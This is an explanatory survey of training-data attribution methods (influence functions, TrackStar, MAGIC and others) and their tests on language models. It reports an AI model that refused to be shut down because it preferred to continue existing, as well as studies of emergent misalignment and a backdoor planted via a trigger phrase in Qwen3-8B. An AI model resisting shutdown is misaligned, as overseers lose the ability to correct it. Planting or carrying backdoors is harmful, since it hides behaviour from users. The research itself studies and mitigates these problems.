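G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × (g/√V), then divide G(z) by its own length

V is the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, which the training software has already estimated. Dividing by √V stops a few large entries from dominating. P is a random projection that shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers. R takes the place of the Hessian. It is the autocorrelation matrix of the shortened gradients, which measures how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The influence score is the dot product of the results for the training text and the query.

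Chang and colleagues estimated R partly from the queries themselves. Their queries all followed templates, such as "… is located in the following country:", and texts that merely resembled a template tended to rank highly. Including the queries in R reduces the weight of what the queries have in common. The scores for one query therefore depend partly on the other queries used.

TrackStar computes one gradient per training text and saves it for all later queries. The saved gradients for 365 million passages filled 87 terabytes. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the gradients grew longer, but the team did not have the memory to try longer ones.

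#### Gradient similarity

The simplest shortcut leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The main problem is that texts with large gradients, which are often long, score highly for almost any query. If the query's gradient is (1, 1), an unrelated long text with gradient (10, −2) scores 8, while a short text with gradient (2, 2) scores only 4, even though its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. Dividing each gradient by its magnitude before taking the dot product gives the cosine similarity, which is 0.55 for the long text and 1 for the short one.

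#### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian in another way. They sample many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and record the losses on the training examples and the query for each set. The Bayesian influence function is

BIF(z, q) = −Cov(L(z), L(q))

where the covariance measures how far the two losses rise and fall together. This is the effect of *adding* weight to z, so the covariance without the minus sign is the effect of removing it.

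The three-point example from earlier shows why this works. We fitted y = θx to the points A(1, 1), B(1, 5) and C(2, 3), which gave θ = 2, and the query was (1, 0). The table gives the losses at three values of θ.

| θ | Query loss | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.805 | 0.405 | 4.805 | 0.320 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 4.500 | 0.500 |
| 2.1 | 2.205 | 0.605 | 4.205 | 0.720 |
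| Covariance with query loss | | 0.013 | −0.040 | 0.027 |

The covariances are in the ratio 1 : −3 : 2, the same as the influence scores of 0.33, −1.00 and 0.67. The covariances' size depends on how widely θ varies, which the training loss determines in the full method. Here, θ has a variance of about 1/6 and B has a covariance of about −1.0.

The sampler starts from the trained parameters. It then repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of training data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. The model has to process every training example under study at each recorded sample. The method can also score individual tokens with little extra computation. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

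Kreer and colleagues point out that EK-FAC's assumptions cause errors that more data cannot remove. But their own method relies on sampling the parameters of a deep network, which is notoriously difficult to do accurately. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they say the method currently scales to about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters, and they list how to choose its settings as an open question.

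| Method | Pass over the training data | What a later query needs |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with TF-IDF | A sample for the curvature, a word search of the corpus, then gradients for 10,000 texts per query | A new search and new gradients |
| EK-FAC with query batching | A sample for the curvature, then one gradient per text for the whole batch of queries | Another pass |
| TRAK | One gradient per example for each trained model, shortened and saved | Only the query's gradient |
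| TrackStar | One gradient per text, shortened and saved | Only the query's gradient |
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per text for each checkpoint | Another pass, unless the user saves the gradients |
| Bayesian influence function | The losses on every example at every sample, plus gradients on random batches | More sampling |

### Who could run the searches

Two other papers used EK-FAC. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) compared how models answer factual and mathematical questions. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) looked for the training data behind a general trait instead of a single answer.

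| Study | Models | Training data searched | Who held the models and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Four research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million passages of 512 tokens (about 5 billion tokens), a fraction of the pretraining corpus | Anthropic held both |
| Ruis and colleagues | Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters | 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens), a sample of the pretraining corpus | Cohere held both, but has published the final version of the larger model |
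| Chang and colleagues | Three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters | All 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of C4 | Google DeepMind trained the models on C4, a public dataset |
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Small datasets used for further training | The weights are open and the datasets are available |

Every team except Kowal and colleagues included people at the company that had trained the models. Kowal and colleagues could work from outside the company because they studied only fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset, and did the fine-tuning themselves.

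### Does an answer come from a few texts or many?

In Grosse and colleagues' work, a score of 1 means that adding a passage to the training data would make the model's answer about 2.7 times as likely. In their plots of eight queries for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still very uneven, with the top 1% of passages accounting for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. The team concluded that typical answers draw on many texts rather than being copied from a few.

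They also checked that the method could detect copying. For six queries that quoted famous passages, the top results always contained the passage, but the scores could be tiny. The top result for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, presumably because one more copy adds little when a model can already complete the line. A low score is therefore not evidence against memorisation, so a user also has to read the top-ranked texts.

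Ruis and colleagues asked whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. They looked for the answer to each one in the 500 documents that most influenced the model's response. They found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the problems with the smaller model, and for 30% of the questions and none of the problems with the larger one.

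Documents that influenced one problem also tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers. For the slope problems, many of these documents explained the method in code or equations, which Ruis and colleagues call procedural knowledge. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Questions that looked like the problems but needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents, so similar wording cannot explain the whole pattern.

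The evidence that the models do not retrieve answers is weaker, because many of the answers may not have been in the sample. The team searched part of it and found documents with intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but none of these documents ranked in the top 500. They found a complete answer for only one problem. They acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Contrary to the team's expectations, the top-ranked documents in the larger model held a greater share of the total influence for the problems than for the factual questions, though this may be noise.

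### Larger models and more abstract links

The most consistent pattern in Grosse and colleagues' results was that influential texts shared words with the query in small models but were related to it in meaning in large ones. One query was a word problem about a girl selling hair clips. For the 810-million-parameter model, an influential passage came from a court case about the clips that hold up a lift. For the 52-billion-parameter model, an influential passage was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

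The effect also appeared across languages. The team took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so the team could also divide each influence score among them. On average, influence was spread evenly across the network. The middle layers linked texts by theme, while the lower and upper layers linked them by shared words. Many earlier studies used only the last layer to save computation, and would have missed these thematic links.

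#### The shutdown query

One query came from a conversation in which researchers asked an AI assistant to agree to be shut down, and it refused, saying that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only had phrases in common with this answer, such as "continue existing". One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spacecraft's computer, Hal, asks why the crew has to leave. The next described a man close to death in a desert.

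Grosse and colleagues see this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters and themes from its training data. If the answer had come from planning, they would have expected texts about complex plans to rank highly, but they found none. They call the absence of such texts only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from many texts, none of which would stand out.

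The assistant was also a larger, fine-tuned model, while the scores come from smaller models that had only been through pretraining. The scores indicate which texts made such an answer possible, but not why the assistant gave it instead of another. The team usually set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, so the published examples may look more sensible than the full rankings. The team doesn't know whether the passages it set aside are errors or real influences.

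#### Word order

Influence depended heavily on word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages mentioned the office before the name. The team tested this with an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that gave the office first strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the name. Sentences that began with "Zorald Pfaff" had much less influence, and deleting the description of his office made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

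Translation gave the same result. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, scored 0.116 for an English-to-Chinese query. When the Chinese came first in each pair, the passage scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to form predictions. If so, learning to predict "Washington" would not change how the model processes the name when it comes first. They caution that influence functions measure small changes around the final parameters, so a model might still learn the reverse direction during training without the scores detecting it. The same limit applies to any ability that requires several layers to change together.

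### Finding a fact and finding its influence

Chang and colleagues tested whether the texts that state a fact are also the ones a model learns it from. They used 5,415 facts and compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model. To measure influence, they trained the already trained model for one more step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, searching all of C4.

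| Method | Facts stated in at least one of the top 10 passages | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Cosine similarity | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 |

Keyword search was much better at finding the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding passages that changed the model's answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, against 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. The influence test may favour gradient methods, because it takes an extra training step along the same gradients that they compare. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the dot product also compares gradients and did badly. Both similarity methods in the table include TrackStar's division by √V, so dividing by length accounts for most of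 the improvement, and the Hessian substitute adds a little more.

Some influential passages gave indirect support. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages only shared part of a name, and a few were irrelevant, such as an ad for a comedy podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues suspect that saturation explains some of the failures. If a model learns a common fact early in training, its gradients for that fact are small by the end, and unrelated passages can outrank the ones it learned the fact from.

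In the same study, TRAK performed well when picking the right sentences from about 300 candidates, but not from millions. It scored 0.401 with the smaller set, on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first, and 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to details of how TRAK handles text and to its not dividing gradients by their length. Influential passages did state the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

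### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

A single answer is a poor stand-in for a general trait such as flattery or malice, because much of its influence comes from its particular wording. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the query's loss with a measure of the trait inside the model. They started with a concept vector v, a direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to the trait, and measured how strongly it is present in the activations a(x) for a test input x:

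f(x) = v · a(x)

The gradient of f with respect to the parameters then replaces the query's gradient, and the rest of the influence calculation stays the same.

The team tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They built four datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model scored the retrained model for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced a score of only about 1, but training on just the few most influential examples produced a score about ten times as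 high.

The user has to name the trait in advance, so the method is less suited to finding problems that nobody suspects. It is also no faster than an ordinary influence function. Both took nearly 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues showed that dropping the Hessian and some other terms gives methods that need much less computation. The simplest, Vector Filter, computes v · a(z) for each training example z, which requires one run of the model and no gradients, and it took 57 seconds. It sometimes failed completely when the bad data had little to do with the trait, as with mistakes in mathematics. But it gave the best results of all on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on the full collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score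 from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked as safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8.

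## Do influence scores predict what happens when the training data change?

Koh and Liang's influence scores closely matched the results of retraining for small models, but researchers who repeated the comparison on deeper networks found much less agreement. Part of the mismatch comes from error in the scores, and the rest arises because "training without this example" can mean starting again from scratch, repeating one particular run, or adjusting a finished model.

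### Retraining tests on deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network that classified iris flowers from a few measurements and was small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it and made the loss more sharply curved, so a straight-line estimate holds over a shorter distance. The Hessian was exact, so these errors cannot come from approximating it.

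They then tested image classifiers. For each network, they picked the test image with the highest loss and compared predicted and actual effects for its 40 most influential training images. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
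| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Koh and Liang used the same kind of small network, and their result held up only for the most influential training images. The correlation fell sharply for training images of modest influence. It also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92.

On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, Basu and colleagues found a correlation below 0.15 for both of the test images they tried. But retraining was not a reliable standard here, because extra training can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. When they trained the finished network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. They suggest removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

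Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that this procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning. But Basu and colleagues had compared the two methods and found that they gave similar correlations, and later results suggest that retraining from scratch makes the scores look worse, if anything.

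### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offered a different reading of the poor results in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the mismatch between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: an influence function describes a small move away from the finished parameters, but training from scratch can end at quite different parameters that fit the data equally well.
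- Proximity gap: damping holds the parameters close to their finished values, and retraining does not.
- Non-convergence gap: if the developers stopped training early, further training changes the network whether or not they remove an example.
- Linearisation error: the influence function extends a straight line where the true response is curved.
- Solver error: methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

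Bae and colleagues measured each part by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, from models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. For neural networks, the three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. They concluded that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which they defined as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

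In plain words, the PBRF starts from the finished network and makes it worse on one example, while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. It is the θ that minimises

(1/n) × Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the finished parameters and z is the example to remove. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far each prediction has moved from the finished network's own prediction. For the loss ½(θx − y)², it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term is damping. With no example to remove, the finished network is already the best solution, even if its training stopped early.

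The three-point model y = θx from earlier shows what this changes. Its points are A(1, 1), B(1, 5) and C(2, 3), and full training ends at θ = 2. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and stops after two steps, each subtracting 0.1 times the sum of the three gradients with respect to θ. The first step takes θ to 1.2 and the second to 1.68. The table shows how far θ then moves from 1.68, with no damping.

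| Removed point | Training continued to the end | PBRF | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| A(1, 1) | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| B(1, 5) | −0.28 | −0.66 | −0.55 |
| C(2, 3) | +1.32 | +0.36 | +0.12 |

Continued training raises θ by 0.32 even when all three points are kept. This shift makes A look almost twice as important as B, although B has a much stronger effect on θ. Neither the PBRF nor the influence function includes the shift. Bae and colleagues argue that, in this respect, influence scores can be more useful than retraining.

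Their results for networks trained on handwritten digits show the same contrast. The table gives the rank correlation between influence scores and three versions of the true effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
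| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removed examples per network, correlations between about -0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance. All of the correlations for the PBRF are distinguishable from zero, but none of those for retraining from scratch are.

Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as their target for language models. They found that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF about as accurately as LiSSA does, but this does not establish that removing a text from pretraining would change an answer by the predicted amount.

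Whether the PBRF is good enough depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues showed that it can identify mislabelled examples, which may be all that someone cleaning a dataset needs. But a publisher who wants to know how a model would have turned out without its books needs the result of retraining, and a close match to the PBRF doesn't provide that.

### Training randomness and MAGIC

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different results, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error of any prediction about retraining accordingly:

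average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second term, because the data do not cause that variation. Ilyas and Engstrom removed it by fixing every random choice, so that the same data always produce the same network. There is then an exact answer to how this network would have turned out with different data.

MAGIC calculates the derivative of the model's output with respect to the weight on each training example, through every step of training. It works backwards from the output, calculating how the examples in each step moved the parameters and how much of that movement remained after the later steps.

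In the two-step model, B's gradient at θ = 0 is −5, so B raised θ by 0.5 in the first step. The second step shrinks any earlier difference in θ to 40%, so 0.2 of that increase remains. B's gradient at θ = 1.2 is −3.8, so B added another 0.38 in the second step. MAGIC therefore predicts that removing B would lower the final θ by 0.58. The next table compares MAGIC's predictions with the results of repeating both steps, leaving out one point at a time.

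| Removed point | Both steps repeated without it | MAGIC | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(1, 1) | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| B(1, 5) | −0.63 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| C(2, 3) | −0.60 | −0.36 | +0.12 |

The ordinary influence function gives the wrong sign for A and C because it counts only their final pull on θ, which is downward once θ has reached 1.68. Both points pulled θ up in the first step. MAGIC includes that step and gets every sign right, though it still underestimates the effect of C.

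#### Results and costs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They removed many random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each one, and calculated the rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the retrained models' outputs. An LDS of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, an open-weight language model from Google, fine-tuned to follow instructions, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy declined when as much as 20% of the data was removed.

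This comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which are designed to predict the average result over many runs. It tests them on a single run, whose result also depends on its particular starting point and data order.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC again with 300 retrained models per removal size. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, its LDS was above 0.99 at both removal sizes.

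MAGIC needs a nearly complete record of training: the starting parameters, the examples used at each step, the training settings, and the optimiser's state before every step, which includes the parameters and any running averages of past gradients. The software can save a few of these states and recompute the others, but only if it can repeat the run exactly. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not abruptly change the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth variation can take work. A developer would therefore have to plan for MAGIC before training begins.

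The other obstacle is computation, since each MAGIC query takes 3 to 5 times as much as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC need more than this for a single query on CIFAR-10, but their computation hardly grows with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by combining queries, since one backward pass can differentiate a weighted sum of many outputs. For 500 queries, their best method for predicting removals used 100 passes and reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories, roughly half the scores MAGIC achieves with 500 passes.

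#### Longer training runs

MAGIC's best results come from fairly short training runs or from fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on language models trained from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. The training problems involved multiplication followed by addition, and the test problems reversed the order, as in (7 + 45) × 3.

The calculation failed for a model with 86 million parameters over a full run of 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step as it passed backwards through training, a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, so 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the derivative's size at each step made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 removed subsets per run, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

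Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a larger model, with 152 million parameters, over four 100-step windows at different stages of learning. The LDS was 0.86 in the window where the model first began to solve the test problems, and at least 0.99 in the other three. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave scores near zero on the same tests. With the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when the team extended a window to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so length may not be the only cause.

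Even a ranking that was accurate for one training run did not hold for others. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between runs was at most 0.09. A high score from one run is therefore weak evidence that a text would matter if the developer retrained the model.

Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the 5% most helpful blocks as in the data overall. They were equally common among the 5% most harmful blocks, so their average score was close to zero. However, when all the worked examples were removed over a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. The sum of the scores would not have predicted this, because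 they nearly cancel. Part of the effect may come from format, because the test problems were laid out like the worked examples.

### Tests on language models

MAGIC requires too much computation for most work on large language models, so researchers usually rely on less demanding methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of these in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they did poorly on most tasks. The team fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and then checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind.

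One dataset mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, and the queries were harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. With equal numbers of each, LiSSA ranked a harmful example first for 95% of queries on Llama 2. With 230 harmless examples, the figure fell to 0.3%. A random choice would have been right 8% of the time, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. The scores may have favoured examples with large gradients, since the formula did not divide gradients by their length. Comparing the model's internal activations for the query and the training example, without using gradients, was right for 97.7% of queries.

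Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failures:

- The Hessian approximation adds little. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, and argue that the Hessian then has few directions of strong curvature. Damping dominates the rest, so the calculation reduces to comparing gradients. In line with this, LiSSA and a method without any Hessian gave almost identical results.
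- It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence methods varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, while the comparison of activations stayed accurate.
- A change in the parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless or on harmful examples moved the parameters of Llama 2 the same distance, but the model then complied with 0.5% of harmful requests in one case and 91% in the other.

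The last explanation is the weakest, because an influence score depends partly on the direction in which the parameters move. The tests also mostly measured whether an example looked relevant, not what would happen if it were removed from the training data.

#### Removing a known source

Before testing influence scores, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which sentences had taught a model something. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one GPT-2-style model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences that had that property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table shows grammar results from their largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and fact results from that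 model and one trained on Wikipedia.

| Property | Example | Top ten with the property, best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | At most 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
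| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | At most 35% | Worse |

To focus on the property, the team ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of a query minus their influence on a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For facts, this subtraction put keyword search at a disadvantage because it cancelled every word except the answer, and keyword search did substantially better without it. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right examples. Someone studying a model's answer often has no matching wrong version to compare it with.

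A sentence without the property could still be relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "himself" after "boy". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences from the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other passed the retraining check.

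Retraining in this study confirmed where an ability came from, but it didn't test whether removing the top-ranked sentences would have the predicted effects. The team also trained each model only once, so the rankings might differ in another run.

#### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting*) tested predicted effects directly on four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to change how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. They then deleted each group or doubled its weight, and fine-tuned again.

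The effects were inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction, and increasing the weight further did not steadily increase them. But when the team kept the selected questions and replaced the answers, the models changed strongly in the intended direction, more than when the team rewrote random examples. The scores identified training examples where a different answer makes a large difference, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of deletion.

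The advantage over random selection was less consistent when Luo and colleagues applied the method to harmful requests. On one benchmark, where a higher score means safer behaviour, the model started at 0.792. Writing refusals into the examples that should most encourage refusal raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples. Writing compliant answers into those same examples lowered it to 0.334, but using random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346.

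### Which counterfactual is the score estimating?

Two influence methods can give different scores without either being wrong. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score has a definite meaning only after the user specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and how the model responds to that change. The methods discussed so far differ in the last two. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the 2024 study of Llama 2 and Mistral.

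| Method | Change to the data | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Remove the example | Trains again |
| MAGIC | Change the example's weight slightly | Repeats the same run |
| Influence function | Change the example's weight slightly | Settles at a nearby minimum |
| Gradient similarity | Give the example extra weight | Takes one more training step |

To separate these differences from approximation error, the team used logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where they could compute the effects accurately. Removing an example and increasing its weight gave different rankings. The ranking based on one training step had almost no correlation with the one based on reaching a new minimum. A poor match between two methods is therefore evidence that one is inaccurate only if both estimate the same thing.

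The choice of behaviour affected the results. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the images in a CIFAR-10 training set and looked for them with TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints. They ranked the images by their effect on either the loss for a set of trusted images, which is the usual choice, or the raw score for the correct class. Removing the top 10% of images and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with the loss and 3.2 points with the raw score. For LiSSA, the raw score was worse than the loss by most measures.

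They also planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, by fine-tuning it on examples in which a trigger phrase led to a wrong answer in certain contexts. They measured how well each method ranked these poisoned examples ahead of the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering scored 0.11. TracIn scored 0.48 when it measured influence on the loss over the whole response, and 0.87 when it measured influence on the raw score of the answer token. The loss over the whole response averages over many tokens unrelated to the backdoor.

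Three other gradient methods reached no more than 0.22 with the same answer score, so specifying the behaviour well was not enough. But the best combination did predict which examples mattered. The backdoor originally worked on 81% of the prompts that should trigger it. After the team removed the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again, the backdoor worked on about 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed little.

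## What does each method need, and what do developers disclose?

Li and colleagues could trace the backdoor in Qwen3-8B because they had the model's weights and had assembled the fine-tuning data themselves. Outsiders rarely have both. Saliency maps and influence functions need different kinds of access, however, and neither requires both a model's internals and its full training data.

### The ingredients of each method

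In the table, ● means the method needs the item, and ○ means the item is optional or only some versions use it. W means a user with the weights can calculate the item by running the model. A dash means the method doesn't use the item.

| Method | Outputs | Output probabilities | Input gradients | Activations | Weights | Training examples | Checkpoints | Training code and data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
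| Masking parts of the input | ● | ○ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad | ● | – | ● | – | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | ● | ○ | ● | – | – | ○ | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | ● | – | – | ● | – | – | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation, LRP | W | W | – | W | ● | – | – | – |
| Influence function, Bayesian influence function, gradient similarity | W | W | – | W | ● | ● | – | – |
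| TRAK | W | W | – | W | ● | ● | – | ○ |
| TracIn | W | W | – | W | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| MAGIC | W | W | – | W | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Leave-one-out retraining | ● | ○ | – | – | – | ● | – | ● |

Masking compares the model's output before and after the user hides part of the input. It works with labels alone, but probabilities also reveal changes too small to alter the label. For example, hiding a patch of an X-ray might lower the probability of pneumonia from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the label.

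The next two rows have a dash under weights because a developer could run the backward pass on its own servers and return only the gradient with respect to the input. In practice, most people who make these maps have the weights. For Integrated Gradients, the model's scores at the input and the baseline are optional because they are used only for the completeness check. Training examples are optional because they are needed only if the user wants an average training image as the baseline. A developer could also return the activations and the gradient that Grad-CAM uses without sharing the weights. Guided backpropagation and LRP use their own rules for the backward pass, so the user needs either the weights or a developer willing to run it with those rules.

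Influence functions need the model's weights and training examples to compute both the gradients and the Hessian. TRAK can combine scores from several trained models, but training extra models requires the training code. TracIn needs checkpoints, and its full version also needs the learning rate at each checkpoint, which it uses to weight that checkpoint. MAGIC needs nearly everything, including the order in which the model saw the data.

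Leave-one-out retraining needs only the training data and code, because the tester trains new models and compares their outputs. It uses none of the finished model's internals.

#### What the final model alone can answer

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, separate three situations, all of which assume that the user has the training data. Besides the data, the user has the training algorithm, a set of checkpoints with details such as learning rates, or only the final model. They argue that a user with only the final model cannot measure how much an example contributed during training, but can measure how sensitive the model is to that example.

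Their standard for sensitivity is further training. Starting from the final parameters, the user trains once on all the data and once without the example, then subtracts one result from the other:

sensitivity = output after further training without the example − output after further training with it

The subtraction removes any change that extra training would have caused anyway. The order of the examples is random, so Wei and colleagues would ideally average the difference over many runs.

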